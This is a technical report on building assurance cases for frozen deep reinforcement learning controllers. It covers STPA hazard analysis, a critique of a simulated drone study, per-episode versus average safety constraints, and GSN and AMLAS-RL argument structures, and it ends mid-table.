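# Assurance cases for deep reinforcement learning controllers in safety-critical systems

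## Deep reinforcement learning controllers and assurance cases

A deep reinforcement learning controller is a neural network that controls a vehicle, an industrial plant or a medical treatment, and that learned to do so by trial and error, mostly in a simulator. An assurance case, which many sources call a safety case, is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers have long written such cases for control software whose rules a programmer wrote and a reviewer could read. A trained network contains no such rules, so people building or assessing its case need other kinds of evidence.

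Interest in these controllers has outpaced that evidence. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, name autonomous driving and energy systems among the areas that attract it, and count the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deployment. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked specialists safety questions about three applications from their own work: keeping small drones clear of obstacles and each other, planning drone routes that save battery, and handling command and control of small autonomous ground vehicles. Asked whether the system can detect situations outside those it trained on, the specialist on batteries and routes replied, "I don't have a complete answer for this", and expected fault detection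 already on board to catch at least the problematic cases. The paper records answers about design and gives no results from flights or drives, so it shows where engineers want to use the technique but not how well it performs there.

### The control loop and the return

At each step $t$, the controller receives the state $s_t$, a set of numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings, and outputs an action $a_t$. The machine and its environment then move to a new state $s_{t+1}$. During training, a reward function returns a number $r_t$ that scores the step. The loop repeats until an end condition such as arrival, collision or an empty battery, and one complete run is called an episode.

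The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The policy is the function that maps what the controller observes to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each possible action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, where the return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

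$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count in the current decision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 for a collision fifty steps ahead counts as about 60. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts as about 0.5, so training gives the controller almost no incentive to avoid the collision.

The word "expected" matters just as much for safety, because it means an average over episodes. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that arrival earns 10 points and a collision loses 100. A policy that always arrives but loses 2 points by taking a detour has an expected return of 8. A policy that passes close to an obstacle and hits it once in a hundred missions has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so training will favor it. Safe reinforcement learning, a family of methods that build safety constraints into training, often caps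 the expected total penalty for violations, which is usually also an average over episodes.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this loop in which a small simulated vehicle delivers goods to a destination. It must not hit an obstacle, and it should spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could harm its load. Three rings of 16 range sensors detect the destination, the zones and the obstacle, giving 48 readings at each step. The action is a pair of wheel speeds, each between −1 and 1. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses them at a constant rate.

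Those 48 readings are also why the policy is a neural network. If each reading could take only ten values, a table with a row for every combination would need $10^{48}$ rows, and no training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. A network replaces the table with a formula that has a fixed number of weights, which training adjusts. The formula then gives an action for every combination of readings, including the vast majority that never came up in training. Those actions may not be sensible, and much of an assurance case is about whether they are.

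### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A developer can fix a controller's weights after training and deploy it as a frozen policy, or let the weights keep changing in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, between "learned" and "learning" AI, and asks for a different method of assurance for each.

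For a frozen policy, the developer can do the main assurance work before use, because the network tested is the one that will run. The developer must consider the full range of operating conditions the product will meet in its life, meaning the environments, disturbances and tasks for which the case claims safety. Monitoring in service then checks whether actual conditions stay within that range. The developer may use data from service to retrain the policy, but each new version needs its own assurance before release.

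None of this carries over to a policy that keeps learning, because nobody can qualify every version of it in advance. The evidence has to show that the learning process never makes the system less safe, or that a safeguard catches any update that does. Bragg and Habli (2018) sketched a case for such a system in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* Its main claims are that the current configuration is safe, that the system can reconfigure itself safely in response to reward or punishment, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. They left the evidence for these claims to later work, and the FAA still treats systems that keep learning as a research topic. From here on, this report mainly covers frozen policies.

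### Hazards, claims and evidence

Bragg and Habli explain basic safety terms using the example of a gas canister. The high-pressure gas is a hazard, a potential source of harm, and the violent rupture of the canister is the accident. Risk combines how likely the accident is with how severe it would be. An engineer can lower the risk by choosing a stronger material or by adding a valve that releases pressure before the canister ruptures.

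An assurance case connects hazards to a conclusion about the system. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used notation for drawing such cases, describes an argument as a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "system X can tolerate single component failures". Claims are supported by narrower claims, and the narrowest are supported by evidence such as a test record, an analysis or a proof. Each claim holds only in a stated context. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) includes the same restriction in its definition, which requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

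Two of the limits that Imrie and colleagues set for their vehicle are enough to build a small assurance case with three levels: the overall claim at the top, the claims that support it in the middle, and the evidence at the bottom.

- Overall claim: the frozen policy drives the delivery vehicle acceptably safely on a site with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, starting with 250 units of energy.
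  - Supporting claim A: the probability of a collision on a mission is at most 0.1.
    - Evidence: logs of test missions from random starting positions, run by a team independent of the developers.
  - Supporting claim B: the vehicle never spends more than 20 timesteps of a mission in unsafe zones.
    - Evidence: the time in unsafe zones, from the same logs.
  - Supporting claim C: collisions and exposure in the zones are the only hazards that matter on this site.
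    - Evidence: the record of a hazard study, with a review by the people who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle.

Writing the case out like this is valuable largely because it makes the case easy to challenge. If the test missions took place in a simulator, claim A also needs evidence about the simulation gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real vehicle respond to the same actions. Claim B contains the word "never", so a finite set of logs could disprove it but not prove it. The overall claim no longer covers what the vehicle is doing if someone parks a second obstacle on the site. A collision on one mission in ten may be acceptable in a demonstration, but few operators would accept that rate for a machine that works near people. Using the notation does not resolve these problems, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that drawing an argument does not make it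 true.

### Why conventional software assurance falls short

Ordinary control software also needs an assurance case, and engineers have an established way to complete the lowest level of that case. The clearest example is DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and sets stricter requirements for the higher levels.

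A written braking requirement might be to stop the wheels if an obstacle is closer than two metres and the vehicle is moving forward. A few lines of code can implement it. Engineers trace the requirement to those lines and back again to check that the code implements the whole requirement and nothing else. A reviewer reading the code can notice a "greater than" typed in place of "less than". Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for this rule: near and moving, near and stationary, and far and moving. Code that no test reaches indicates a gap in the requirements or the tests, or a function that nobody asked for.

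If a trained network does the braking, the two-metre threshold is no longer in a particular line of code but results from thousands of weights acting together. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed the objectives of DO-178C for such networks. They regard it as practically impossible to trace a weight's value to a function the network performs. According to the FAA, traceability is lost between the broad and detailed requirements. A designer can normally explain how each detailed requirement was derived from a broader one, whereas a learned network replaces the detailed requirements and comes with no such explanation.

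Review becomes less useful for the same reason. A reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies and adds correctly without learning anything about when the vehicle brakes. Structural coverage is affected most, because a typical network runs the same short sequence of arithmetic whatever the input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which one randomly picked test input covered 100 per cent of the code. A developer can therefore still meet the coverage objective, but doing so no longer helps to find unintended behaviour.

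DO-178C allows developers to treat a network's weights as a configuration file, but it then requires them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Engineers can do that for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

Much of the conventional process still applies, including planning, configuration management, quality assurance and tests against requirements for the system's overall behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a frozen network can meet every objective at level D, the grade for minor failures, because the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply there. The FAA considers that level D may suit small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could lead to loss of control. The conventional process falls short at levels A to C, which cover most flight control in crewed aircraft. Tambon, Laberge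 and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and found no established method of certification for software that learns its rules from data. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

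### What sets reinforcement learning apart from a trained classifier

The last few paragraphs apply equally to a network that recognises pedestrians in photographs. Reinforcement learning adds three difficulties: there is no labelled correct answer for each state, the policy's actions determine which states come next, and errors build up over an episode.

Developers of an image classifier have labelled pictures, so they can hold some back, measure the error rate on them and report it in the assurance case. Tambon and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, only reward. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the delivery vehicle may pass it on the left or the right, and either may be acceptable as long as the vehicle does not switch sides halfway. Imrie and colleagues conclude that safety is hard to define for single pairs of state and action, and that it should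 be analysed over sequences of steps. As a result, the safety requirements for the network overlap with those for the whole machine, and they are the same for the delivery vehicle, where the network has complete control.

A policy that turns a vehicle left changes what it will see next, whereas a classifier that misreads one photograph has no influence on which photograph follows. Marzari and colleagues describe this as the policy shaping the distribution of states that it meets. This complicates an assurance case because test data reflect the policy that produced them. If developers retrain the network, even to fix a single fault, it may steer the vehicle into places that the old logs hardly cover.

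Small errors can also add up. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy may respond stably to sensor noise at every step and still violate a safety limit over a long run. A vehicle that drifts one centimetre per step towards a wall has moved two and a half metres after 250 steps, though no single action looked wrong. The risk from rare errors also grows with the number of steps. If each step carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous action, a mission of 250 steps would include at least one such action with probability $1 - 0.999^{250}$, or about 22 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because one bad action can put the vehicle in a state that training seldom visited, where another bad action is more likely.

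## From hazards to requirements a policy can be tested against

The delivery vehicle's case in the previous section started from limits that someone had already set. A real project has to derive them, normally through a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Traditional methods such as fault tree analysis trace accidents back to failures of individual parts. They suit a conventional drone, which has separate modules for navigation, stability and obstacle avoidance. A drone whose policy maps sensor readings directly to motor commands has no obstacle avoidance module to examine, and it can fly into a tree without any part failing.

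System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a better fit because it treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson developed it for complex systems in which people, software and machinery interact.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps. In the first, stakeholders name the losses they will not accept, such as an injury, a damaged vehicle or a failed mission. The analyst then lists the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, which is a narrower meaning than Bragg and Habli give the word. An example is "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this sense because it is a cause, and "aircraft in flight" is not one because an aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose. A hazard can occur without a loss,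 as when a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it away from the town.

Inverting a hazard produces a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. A second kind of constraint specifies what the system must do if the hazard occurs anyway, in this case detect the violation and prevent a collision.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops in which a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. If an autopilot's process model shows the aircraft descending when it is actually climbing, a correct rule can produce a dangerous command. An analyst can look up a conventional autopilot's process model in its design documents, but a neural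 network has no document that describes its process model.

In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions and asks when each could lead to a hazard. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list the four types of unsafe control action, illustrated here with a vehicle's brakes:

- The controller does not provide an action that is needed. It fails to brake for a pedestrian.
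- It provides an action that causes a hazard. It brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind.
- It provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order. It brakes when there is no longer room to stop.
- It stops the action too soon or continues it too long. It releases the brakes while the vehicle is still rolling towards the pedestrian.

Each entry also needs a context. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving", followed by the number of the hazard it leads to. The same command is harmless when the vehicle is stationary. The four types are meant to cover every way a control action can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts and can miss some.

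In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action might occur. For example, a sensor may have failed, or a requirement may have been wrong. The analyst also looks for cases where the controller gives a safe command but the machine does not carry it out. These explanations, called loss scenarios, are used to derive safety requirements, design changes and test cases.

### RL-STPA and the drone study

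*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a controller that is a single network. It keeps the first step and replaces the control structure with a division of the mission into phases. Developers still train the policy on the whole mission but test it one phase at a time. They can identify the phases from the mission's timeline, from groups of states in which the network's internal activity looks similar, or from experts' advice.

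Testers then rely largely on perturbation tests to find loss scenarios. They change the simulated conditions in steps, adding sensor noise, blocking up to half the field of view, delaying the controls by up to five timesteps or raising the wind to 40 miles per hour, and look for patterns in the episodes that go wrong. The results lead to limits on where operators may use the policy and to changes in the reward function and training conditions. The developers retrain and repeat the analysis until the policy meets the safety criteria.

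This makes the analysis workable for a network, but perturbation tests can only reveal failures under the disturbances the testers chose to include, whereas someone studying a control diagram may think of a failure that nobody has simulated. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare cases and depends on the fidelity of the simulator.

They demonstrate it on a simulated quadrotor, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0, that delivers packages in a forest. It must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 m of its target. The team identified four losses: death or injury, property damage, a damaged or destroyed drone, and a failed mission. They listed three hazards:

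- The drone violates the minimum separation from obstacles.
- It fails to reach its destination.
- It fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

Two constraints follow from the first hazard. The drone must keep 0.25 m from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

The team trained the policy for 20 million timesteps. They divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results concern obstacle avoidance. In each episode, the drone started a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a point the same distance beyond it. Each condition had 20 episodes, so each percentage below corresponds to a small whole number of flights.

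| Wind (m/s) | Success rate | Successful episodes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 2.25 | 100% | 20 |
| 4.5 | 95% | 19 |
| 9 | 55% | 11 |
| 18 | 40% | 8 |

The success rate was 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees instead of one and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak around the cluster, and sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in the 9 m/s wind. They classify this as the fourth type of unsafe control action, although that type properly concerns how long an action lasts. The category fits poorly because "avoid the obstacle" is the analysts' name for a pattern in a long series of commands, not a command that the network issues. The finding therefore describes what the drone did but does not explain why the network did it.

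### Is the drone safe in winds up to 4.5 m/s?

Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy where conditions closely match its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and winds up to 4.5 m/s.

The main problem is the separation limit. In the easiest condition, with one tree and no wind, every flight succeeded, but the drone still came within 0.25 m of the tree. The first hazard on the team's list had therefore occurred, and the first constraint had failed. The team does not count this as a loss scenario because no loss followed. Under STPA's definition, however, a hazard does not require a loss, just as a favourable wind does not remove the hazard in the chemical plant example. In the table, a flight succeeds if the drone gets past the tree, whereas the hazard analysis called for a test of whether it kept the required separation.

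Slides from the same team, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, September 2025), describe the minimum separation as maintained in the baseline condition. The paper contradicts the slides and is more credible, because it also explains that the team added a penalty to the reward function for flying too close.

The small number of flights is another weakness. One of the 20 flights at 4.5 m/s failed, although that wind speed is within the range described as safe. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be weak evidence, since a drone that fails one flight in ten has a 12 per cent chance of completing all 20. The results also do not cover takeoff, landing, or whether the system would detect and respond to a separation violation.

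The study supports a narrower claim, that in simulation the drone got past a single tree in 59 of 60 flights in winds up to 4.5 m/s, but did not reliably keep the required distance. This result is useful to a developer, who now knows what to fix. The team added training in progressively stronger winds, and according to the slides, success rose from 55 to 95 per cent. That figure also doesn't measure whether the drone kept the required distance, and it applies only to the retrained policy.

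### Hazards outside the policy

A perturbation test examines the trained policy, but a hazard may come from how developers trained it or from the equipment around it. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and 29 of them modelled only the system in operation. Their extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds the development process to the control structure and treats the developer as a controller whose actions can also be unsafe. Applied to an emergency brake trained by deep reinforcement learning, it identified an incomplete reward function and badly chosen training settings as unsafe control actions.

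They rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but this is their own judgement of one example, with no independent count of hazards found or missed. Several of the resulting safety requirements are general advice, such as balancing exploration of new actions with use of known good ones. This advice may improve training, but it gives no criterion for deciding whether a brake passes or fails a test.

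A medical example covers more of the system outside the network. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to an insulin controller under development in Canada. In this device, an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures the patient's glucose, a reinforcement learning policy sets the amount and timing of each insulin dose without human approval, and a pump delivers the dose. One of the researchers on the analysis develops algorithms of this kind.

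For the device itself the hazards were simple: it delivers more insulin than the patient needs, or less. The analysis found 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios. Two of the seven concern the algorithm, namely poor design or training and a badly designed reward function. The other five lie outside it:

- The glucose sensor gives wrong readings.
- The sensor is physically broken.
- The sensor takes readings more or less often than expected.
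- The pump, its valves or its tubes are damaged.
- The pump's own controller is out of tune with the policy's commands.

The diagram also showed that the patient cannot send feedback directly to the policy or the pump. The policy receives data about the patient only through the sensor, so a fault in that one sensor can make the whole loop act on wrong data.

Rismani and colleagues repeated the analysis for the design of the policy and for its use in patient care. In design, they found that a reward function might favour quick drops in glucose over long-term health, and that a narrow training environment might leave out some groups of patients. In use, a doctor might prescribe the device to someone it does not suit, a caregiver might misread an alert, or the battery might run down. A simulator that models only glucose and insulin could not reveal any of the failures in use.

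The device is still at the research stage, and the analysts brainstormed the scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. A safety team therefore can't use their list to estimate risk, but can use it to decide where to look for hazards and what to test. For the scenario about sampling, for instance, the team would set a limit on the time between readings and run test episodes in which readings arrive late.

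### Average limits and limits on each episode

A constraint such as "keep 0.25 m from obstacles" is still not a complete requirement, because it does not establish how often the drone may break it, if at all. Developers who train policies with safety constraints usually answer this with an average. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step produces a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

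$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit on the expected total cost. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most methods of this family work with cumulative costs.

Like the expected return, an average cost can hide rare disasters. Suppose policy A crashes on one mission in 1,000, at a cost of 100, and has no cost on the rest, while policy B makes a slightly rough landing on every mission, at a cost of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, both average 0.1 per mission, but a fleet flying 1,000 missions a day would crash about once a day under policy A and never under policy B.

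A limit on each episode distinguishes between them. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a probabilistic form, in which the total cost may exceed a threshold $\eta$ with probability at most $\epsilon$:

$$P\left(\sum_t c_t > \eta\right) \le \epsilon$$

The strictest version sets $\epsilon$ to zero, so the total must stay within the threshold with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this an almost sure constraint.

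| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0.1 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Cost above 1 in at most one episode in 10,000 | Fails | Meets it |
| Cost above 1 with probability zero | Fails | Meets it |

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) demonstrates the difference with a small problem. Each time the policy chooses "left", it gains one unit of reward and incurs one unit of damage, and choosing "right" stops both. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If damage may average at most $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step. With $c = 5$, both policies average 5 units each of damage and reward. Under the average limit, though, about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 reaches 20 or more.

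*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitable cost, an average limit can imply a probabilistic one. For the drone, the cost could be 1 for every timestep it spends too close to an obstacle, with no discounting. The average number of such timesteps per flight is always at least as large as the probability of having any, so keeping the average at or below 0.001 does the same for the probability. The reverse is not true. A drone that gets too close on one flight in 2,000, and stays there for 50 timesteps each time, has a probability of 0.0005, which is within the limit, but an average of 0.025, which is 25 times over it.

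Discounting weakens this link. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at timestep 250 counts only 8% as much as one at the start. A developer can reasonably train with a discounted average and then test against a limit on each episode, but the assurance case is flawed if it presents the discounted average as evidence that the policy meets the per-episode limit.

### Probabilities and absolute bans

Some requirements apply at every timestep rather than to a total. The drone's separation limit is one, because keeping a distance of 2 m for nine minutes does not make a few seconds at 0.1 m acceptable. Such a requirement can either limit the probability of a violation or ban violations altogether.

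A requirement that bans an outcome must state the range of disturbances it covers. No drone can keep its distance from trees in every wind, so "never comes within 0.25 m" needs a condition such as "in any wind up to 4.5 m/s". The ban also needs either a proof that the controller obeys it or a separate mechanism that blocks the dangerous action. Bans therefore work best for limits that engineers can enforce directly, such as a maximum insulin dose built into the pump. A limit on the probability of the outcome is more realistic where the outcome depends on weather, traffic or a patient's metabolism.

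*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers constraints that must hold even while the policy is learning. Such constraints are essential if training takes place on a real machine or a patient. If the policy is trained in a simulator and then frozen, crashes during training hurt nobody, so the constraints can apply to the finished policy alone.

Whoever writes the requirement should also check that testers can determine whether an episode met it. A distance of 0.25 m is easy to measure. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* also describes constraints with no exact formula, for which a developer has to train a second model to classify actions as acceptable or not. The assurance case then needs evidence about that model too.

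### Exposure and operating conditions

A probability has to refer to some amount of use. The drone study measured success for each obstacle passed, but a delivery through a forest involves many obstacles. If the drone has a 95 per cent chance of getting past each one, and the attempts are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting past ten in a row.

A failure rate can also fall per hour without falling per mission. If developers halve the drone's speed and it hits trees just as often per delivery, its collision rate per hour halves because each delivery takes twice as long, but people in the forest are no safer. A rate per mission suits a machine whose missions are all similar, while a rate per hour makes more sense for one that runs continuously, like an insulin pump.

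The requirement should also set a separate limit for each wind speed, because an average over operating conditions can hide a dangerous one. If nine flights in ten take place in still air and the tenth in a 9 m/s wind, the drone's overall success rate would be 95.5 per cent. That is higher than its success rate at 4.5 m/s, even though the drone fails almost half the time at 9 m/s.

With these choices made, the drone's separation constraint might become: "On a delivery flight of up to ten minutes through forest, at any steady wind speed up to 4.5 m/s, the probability that the drone comes within 0.25 m of an obstacle at any moment is at most 1 in 1,000." The ten minutes and the 1 in 1,000 are only illustrations. A tester can mark each flight against this requirement as a pass or a fail. A drone that met the requirement would have at most a 2 per cent chance of any violation in 20 flights. The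 drone in the study violated the separation limit in its 20 windless flights past a single tree, so it would almost certainly fail the requirement.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Hazard analysis can establish what might go wrong, but not whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough. According to the *STPA Handbook*, management, regulators or customers may define the losses to consider. The same groups have a claim to decide how much of each loss to tolerate, and they may disagree. Rismani and colleagues list about ten parties with an interest in the insulin controller, including patients, caregivers, doctors, the sensor manufacturer and the government that might subsidise the device. A patient may accept a slightly higher risk in return for more freedom, while a regulator may not.

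Safety engineers commonly use two rules together. The first sets a fixed ceiling on risk. The second requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means making improvements until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. Both rules are needed because a drone can still be too dangerous to fly after a team has done everything practicable, and a drone below the ceiling may still have a fault that would be cheap to fix.

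A third approach is to require the new controller to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number, but the result depends on what the controller is compared with. Rismani and colleagues explain that people with diabetes currently either inject insulin themselves or use an artificial pancreas whose algorithm involves no machine learning. A learned controller might be safer than manual injection but less safe than the existing device. The drone study includes no conventional controller flown in the same winds, so its 95 per cent figure cannot show that the learned controller is at least as safe as a conventional one.

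Comparing total collisions can also mislead. Suppose the old controller hits ten trees in 10,000 missions, and the new one hits five trees and one person in the same number. The new controller has fewer collisions, but few people would call it safer. The comparison has to treat each kind of loss separately, and sometimes each group of people. Clinical trials of insulin often exclude patients with other illnesses, so a controller could improve the average outcome while giving those patients worse doses.

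Whoever sets the acceptable failure rate should do so before seeing the test results. Senczyszyn and colleagues did not state one in advance. They accepted 95 per cent success at 4.5 m/s and excluded the three-tree cluster, where success was 90 per cent, which implies a pass mark between the two. A pass mark chosen this way depends on how well the tested policy happened to perform.

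## How the argument is structured and what standards ask of it

A developer with an agreed failure rate still has to argue that the controller meets it. The delivery vehicle's case fitted into a short list, but real cases soon become too long for that format. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) cites a case for an air traffic control system that fills more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents. Reviewers need to see which claim each document supports, and engineers usually show this in a diagram.

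### Goal Structuring Notation and an argument for reinforcement learning

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used notation for these diagrams. It has a small set of shapes:

| Element | Shape | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how narrower claims support a broader one |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Defines a term or condition that a claim depends on |
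| Solution | Circle | Refers to the evidence |
| Assumption or justification | Oval marked A or J | Records what the argument takes for granted, or why a step is reasonable |
| Undeveloped element | Small diamond | Marks a claim that still needs support |

One type of arrow links a claim to whatever supports it, and another links it to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself through a chain of other claims.

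Bragg and Habli used this notation for their 2018 argument. The top claim, G1, is that the reinforcement learning system is acceptably safe. Context boxes attached to G1 define "acceptably safe", the system, its environment and its stakeholders. The environment needs to be defined with particular care because it supplies the rewards and costs the system learns from.

Below the top claim is a strategy, S1, labelled "Argument based on system reconfiguration". Under it are four claims, one for each condition the system can be in:

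- G2: the system is in a safe configuration.
- G3: it can reconfigure itself safely after a reward or punishment, without introducing new hazardous behaviour.
- G4: if it cannot do so, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- G5: it is in a fail-safe state.

If the insulin controller from the previous section kept adjusting its weights to suit each patient, G2 would be the claim that its current weights give safe doses. G3 would be the claim that an update after a bad night creates no new way to overdose the patient. Under G4, the device would have to switch safely to something simpler, such as a fixed dosing schedule, if no safe update were possible. Under G5, that schedule would have to be safe for as long as it was in use. G5 is harder to support than it looks, because the patient still needs insulin and the device cannot just turn itself off.

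The argument also depends on detecting when the system should switch from one state to another. Bragg and Habli therefore call for monitoring that detects warning signs before an accident, whereas traditional safety metrics count past accidents. They also warn that excessive constraints can make a system less safe overall. In the insulin example, a monitor that raised frequent false alarms would repeatedly switch the patient to the cruder schedule.

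This argument assumes a system that keeps adapting. A frozen policy never reconfigures itself, so G3 does not apply. G4 and G5 still matter because even a frozen policy may need something to take over from it. The case then depends almost entirely on G2, which Bragg and Habli leave undeveloped, noting only that verification and validation evidence would probably support it. A case for a frozen policy has to break G2 down into more specific claims.

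### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that does much of this work for other kinds of machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. At each stage, the team does some engineering, collects the resulting evidence and uses it to complete a pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks to fill in. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that using one inappropriately can be dangerous.

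Their worked example is a component that detects stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images.

1. Scoping. The team works out what the car needs from the component, whatever technology it uses. Starting from how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and how many it will pass, they arrive at a requirement to detect a sign in 95 per cent of camera frames within 80 metres of it.
2. Requirements. The team translates this into measures for training and testing. The detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors in position. It must do so across set levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
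3. Data. The team specifies and collects three data sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
4. Learning. The developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their design choices and pick one that passes their own tests.
5. Verification. The model faces data that played no part in its development. These data deliberately include too many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Mathematical proofs can add to the test results.
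6. Deployment. Engineers install the model on its real hardware, repeat the verification there and arrange for monitoring in service.

The argument can fail in the step from one stage to the next. If testers apply the 95 per cent figure to the pooled frames, a detector could meet it while missing one of every twenty signs in every frame, and the car would drive through the junction at that sign. The pattern for stage two therefore includes a separate claim that the machine-learning requirements are a valid development of the original safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest supporting this claim by having domain experts review the requirements, or by simulating a system that meets them and checking whether anything still goes wrong.

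Stage six continues after release. Clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard its designers had not identified, in which the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue map. The team therefore returned to the hazard analysis behind stage one.

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before use. Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work, but one team has applied AMLAS to a reinforcement learning system, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment, and then on how a recommendation might lead to it.

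### What AMLAS-RL changes

In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues published AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. It keeps all six stages and leaves the first unchanged. The largest change is in stage three. Reinforcement learning has no fixed collection of examples to specify and divide, so a team using AMLAS-RL writes three plans instead of assembling three data sets.

The training plan describes how the policy will learn, including the simulator, how episodes start and end, how the policy receives its observations and how the developers will track progress. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the trained policy themselves. A separate team writes the verification plan, which is designed to show whether and when the policy fails. The developers cannot see this plan while they are building the system.

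Withholding the verification plan prevents the developers from training the policy specifically to pass it. If they knew that the verification scenarios would start vehicles close to an obstacle, they could add many such starts to the training and pass without improving the policy anywhere else. This protection weakens over time, because the developers need to know something about each failure to fix it, and after a few rounds they will have learned much of the plan. The verification team should then write new scenarios, or at least record how many attempts the developers have had.

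AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Imrie and colleagues apply all four requirements to the states that a simulator generates.

| Property | Labelled data | States from a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images come from the same type of camera as the product uses | The simulated inputs match what the deployed system will receive |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct | The simulator reproduces how the real system responds |
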